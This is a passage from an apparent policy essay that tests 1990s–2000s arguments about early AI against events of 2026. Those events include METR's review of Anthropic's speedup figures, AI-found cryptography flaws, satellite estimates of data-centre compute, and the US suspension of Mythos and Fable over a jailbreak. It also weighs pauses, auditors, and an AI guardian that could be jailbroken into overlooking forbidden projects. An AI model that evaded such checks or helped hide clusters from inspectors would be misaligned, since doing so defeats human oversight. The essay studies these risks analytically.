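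Outsiders can't easily find out. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The general conclusion was made public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) brought it to a wide audience the same day, but readers had to take it largely on trust.

In an earlier report, in August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The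 public statement was not false, but "about two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Finney was right that the public would learn about AI long before any takeoff, but Brian Atkins's doubts about how well informed the public would be have proved more accurate.

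### Whether AI reduces other dangers

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI early partly because it could protect people from other dangers. This can't be tested until a superintelligence exists. But Yudkowsky also argued in 2001 that AIs of roughly human ability could work on defences and refuse to design weapons, and current models are capable enough to test part of that claim. The best evidence comes from computer security, where defenders should also have the easiest time because they can send out fixes over the internet.

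In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on cyber defence. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and urged them to use this "defenders' window". They also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so defenders who fix them quickly could end up safer than before, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers search the same software with similar tools. This period resembles the "time of danger" that Drexler expected before the first shields. Its length depends on how quickly people repair flaws as well as how quickly they find them, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. Even the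 companies that build the models can act too slowly. Insurance Journal also reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is a more serious test, because a flaw in its mathematics affects everyone who relies on it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

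Then, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies planned to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they had restricted access to the research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they would not publish their methods.

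An advocate of early AI can fairly point out that the flaws AI revealed were always there, and that the first people to find them, as far as anyone knows, warned the defenders. It would have been much worse if a criminal group or a hostile government had found them first and kept quiet. But a replacement was ready only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. Users of a system without a replacement would have had nothing to switch to, even with the warning.

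The two companies found the weaknesses separately and within months of each other, which is also a reason to doubt that secrecy will last. A third laboratory could probably find them too, and the companies noted that not all such laboratories are American. Everyone who uses the older methods now has to replace them before someone else finds the weaknesses. Joy warned in 2000 about dangers that require only knowledge to create. This is a mild example, since nobody dies when a cipher fails and most users can replace it.

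Restricting access also makes the claims harder to check. The cryptography post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explained that anyone could confirm the July attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. A subtle improvement like the one against AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. AI can therefore produce discoveries faster than people can decide what to do about them, even when it is used for defence.

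### What would settle the disagreement

Whether AI can work as a shield depends largely on whether defenders can repair a newly discovered weakness everywhere it matters before attackers use it, when both have AI of similar quality. We could learn the answer for software within a few years. If the number of exploited flaws fell steadily while attackers' tools kept improving, that would support the early advocates' hope. If the number rose, there would be little reason to expect better results in biology, where repairs take longer because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. Even a good average record would not be enough against the worst dangers, because a single plague or replicator that got through could outweigh thousands of successful repairs.

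The most important part of the 1999 argument was about a superintelligence that chose to protect people. Ordinary software security work can show whether AI is useful to defenders, but even success there would not show whether a far more capable AI would stay on their side, and Yudkowsky himself no longer expects that it would.

To judge how fast the danger would arrive, researchers need a longer series of measurements like METR's, covering several companies and a period in which AI takes over most of the research. Hibbard's belief that there would be time to regulate would look sound if progress levelled off even with AI doing nearly all the work. If progress kept accelerating, it would be much harder to dismiss Yudkowsky's old insistence on getting the first AI right. Companies already hold some of the data that would show governments how much time they have, but publishing it could shorten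 that time by helping competitors go faster.

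## Whether dangerous research can be found and stopped, and by whom

In 2000 Brian Atkins thought a government could enforce a ban on AI only by watching every line of code that every hacker typed. Like many people on the lists, he pictured AI as a program that somebody might write on an ordinary computer. If that had been right, a ban would probably have failed no matter who enforced it. But developers now train the most capable AIs on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that satellites can photograph. The success of a ban therefore depends more on whether governments and companies are willing to stop, and on whom people would trust to make them stop.

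### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the size of data centres without going inside. One is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows how much power its computers can use.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the cooling units in satellite images and calculated that four of the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They left out a group of nearly identical buildings that had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Water vapour above a tower and coloured "ghosts" around the moving fans helped them tell which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably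 inside. They estimated that the three working buildings had as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, or about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land for the computing site at Horinger in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so a watchful rival had about 20 months' notice. The site now performs about 160,000 times as many operations per second as Hibbard's 2003 draft law would have allowed without a licence.

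But Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so satellite images alone could not show whether Horinger complied with a treaty limit of 100,000. The images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new AI or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a scheme for checking who the customers are.

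Huawei also operated openly. It published documents about its servers, and a local government announced the completion of one of the buildings. A state that meant to cheat could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Epoch AI's success at Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure an open site, but weak evidence that they could find a secret one.

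Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to get the missing information from the developers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a confidential national register of the most advanced models. Developers would report how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Officials would learn much that they could not learn from cameras. But the scheme depends on developers wanting customers, so it would not work on a laboratory that kept its AI to itself.

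### Why size may stop being a reliable sign

Hibbard wanted to control chips because few factories made them, and that is still a good reason. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

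People can use chips without owning them, though. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power China rents from foreign data centres at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rented machines already have about 12 times the computing power of Horinger. Renting leaves records, but an inspector could check them only if the country hosting the machines cooperates.

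| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Example | How an inspector might detect misuse |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 | The most that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow without monitoring | Sales records, informers or searches |
| 81,000 | Horinger | Satellite images, then inspections inside |
| About 1 million | Foreign computing power rented by China | Customer records in other countries |
| About 1.1 million | Colossus 2 | Satellite images, then inspections inside |

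A server with eight such chips draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A limit that low would therefore be much harder to enforce than one aimed at places like Horinger.

More efficient training methods could force governments to lower the limit anyway. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an AI that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 2,500 in five years and about 80 in ten. A halt would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted, even if nobody built another large data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research into more efficient methods for this reason, but such research needs far less equipment than a large training run, so inspectors would have to watch what people wrote on their own computers, as Atkins predicted.

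Open-weight models are a separate difficulty. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, can run the model and change it. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The US federal government may also struggle to prevent publication. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to regulating such models.

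Large data centres therefore give governments a temporary opportunity to find and stop dangerous research. The first AI with a new and dangerous ability will probably come from a site that outsiders can see, but later copies and cheaper imitations may not.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Hibbard predicted that the public would demand regulation once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking, and officials acted within weeks, without waiting for a public movement. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order called this voluntary and said that it did not authorise compulsory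 licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos or a related model, Fable, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

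Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had discovered the method (MLex, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

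A government can evidently have an AI withdrawn within a day if the developer is in its own country, obeys the law and keeps the model on computers the developer controls. But the order, as Anthropic described it, restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop the company from developing stronger ones. Leitl and Hibbard had both worried about what might happen inside the laboratory.

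The legal basis was also doubtful. A post on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules a "strained fit", and Just Security, a legal website, had argued that the president could not impose compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. Other companies became more cautious anyway. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July officials approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called this licensing in all but name. The think tank is often critical of Trump, but its description fits what happened. In October its technology policy specialist, Conner (2026), pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, that the administration had still not published its framework,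 so the public did not know which models it covered.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

The White House also made an agreement with the companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 3 December announced deadlines for some of the promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending the meeting. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies committed to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

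Unlike satellites and the June order, the accord covers what happens inside companies, and outside auditors may notice what a company's own staff have missed. But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

Even a strict auditor might not know what to look for. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that an AI capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so developers might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Yudkowsky said much the same to Hibbard in 2003. This is a strong objection to using audits to certify that an AI is safe, but a weaker one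 to using them to check plain facts, such as whether a company stopped a training run when it said it would.

### What six weeks of waiting achieved

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No accident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

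The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the median in the group's model is only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have and use what they find in the next run.

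Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. He suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their work doesn't independently confirm the project's estimates. Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods were similar, with very wide uncertainty. If these estimates are even roughly right, Amodei's proposals would gain far less than the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in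 thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

A company that stopped everything would gain more time, but its lead over the next company would limit how much. If the leader is three months ahead and stops, its nearest rival reaches the same point about three months later. If every US company stopped, the gain would depend on their lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. The gain might be somewhat longer than the lead, because some developers train their models on the answers of more advanced ones and would lose that source of training data. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on this practice among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no company or country could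 gain by stopping alone.

The estimate of two to three days measures only time. If the six-week delay prevents a spy from stealing the new model's weights, or leads Anthropic to find a fault in the model's training, it could be worth far more. The delay also shows that a company can pause voluntarily and tell the public, which may make it easier for others to follow, though it doesn't show that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

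### Who should hold the power

In 2000, Yudkowsky advised trusting the engineer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best present-day case for at least relying on engineers. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can improve the others. He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, the rivals soon take an interest in it. Engineers also know the most and can act before any law exists, as Anthropic did in November.

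At worst, researchers whose salaries and reputations depend on continuing will misjudge a danger that everyone else has to share. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that races to the front to set a good example makes its rivals race too. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both the release of a model and its training inside the company, rather than asking for the trust that Yudkowsky offered. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, despite expecting "many huge problems", because the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

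An elected government can bind every company in its territory and make treaties with other countries, and voters can remove it. But an official who decides in secret which AIs people may use could give political allies an advantage. The Center for American Progress imagined the Republican Party getting early access to a new model before an election while the Democrats did not. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to discover. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is unclear whether the June order came from concern about safety or from hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the government.

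The AI Futures Project wants an international slowdown, which would require much more power to enforce. In a discussion of its plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked who would set the speed and what would stop them from creating scarcity for their own profit. The reader also imagined immigration officers being sent to hunt for illegal data centres, with a larger budget and little concern for mistakes. Another reader answered that officers could close a data centre and tell the staff to go home, which is much less harmful than deporting people. That is a good answer as long as illegal projects need a large building, but if the limit falls to a few chips, the police will have to search offices and homes.

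Many rivals could instead restrain one another, as Billy Brown hoped in 1998. There would be no central authority to capture, and each developer's competitors would have a reason to expose its faults. Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable's safeguards that outside testers had missed, although the government's response was out of proportion if Anthropic's account of the flaw is right. In the worst case, no rival dares to stop and a single careless one could cause a disaster. Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and an official in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States. In 2026 rivals were better at finding faults in each other's products than at slowing each other down.

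An AI guardian could be a better inspector than any of them. It might examine every training run without revealing trade secrets, apply the same rules to every country, and react quickly enough to stop a hard takeoff. In the worst case, its goals would be wrong or its builders would have secretly kept control of it, and people might never be able to remove it. No AI has such authority, so the evidence is indirect, but the June dispute is discouraging. Anthropic wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who jailbroke a guardian might persuade it to overlook a forbidden project. Anthropic could switch Fable off and repair it, but that might not be possible with a guardian strong enough to stop everyone else.

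A government bound by published rules and court review seems the least dangerous of the four for now, because people can correct its mistakes. Even the June order, which lacked most of these protections, lasted less than three weeks. This advantage depends on progress being slow enough for courts and voters to react, and it does nothing about other countries. If Yudkowsky's old expectation of a takeoff within hours or days proved right, the engineers would hold the power in practice, regardless of the law.

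### What would settle it

The best test would be a halt signed by the United States and China, with inspectors inside declared data centres. If it lasted for years and inspectors caught the projects that tried to evade it, the old claim that nobody can enforce a ban would look wrong. If a signatory secretly trained a more powerful AI, that would support Drexler's and More's warnings about disarming only the responsible side.

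A halt with no detected violations would be harder to interpret, because successful cheating and honest compliance look the same from outside. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme shows how long a treaty can appear to work while it is being violated. To reduce this doubt, governments could agree to hide computer clusters of various sizes and see which ones the other side's inspectors found. They could then estimate the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably detect. A halt is enforceable only while that cluster is smaller than the smallest one able to train a dangerous AI, and the gap would narrow as training needed less computing power.

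Such a test would not show whether the enforcers could be trusted. To judge that, people would need to see a court overrule a government that blocked a model for political reasons, or a company stop when an auditor told it to, even though stopping hurt its business. The auditors due by 31 December may provide the first example, if they are allowed to publish what they find.
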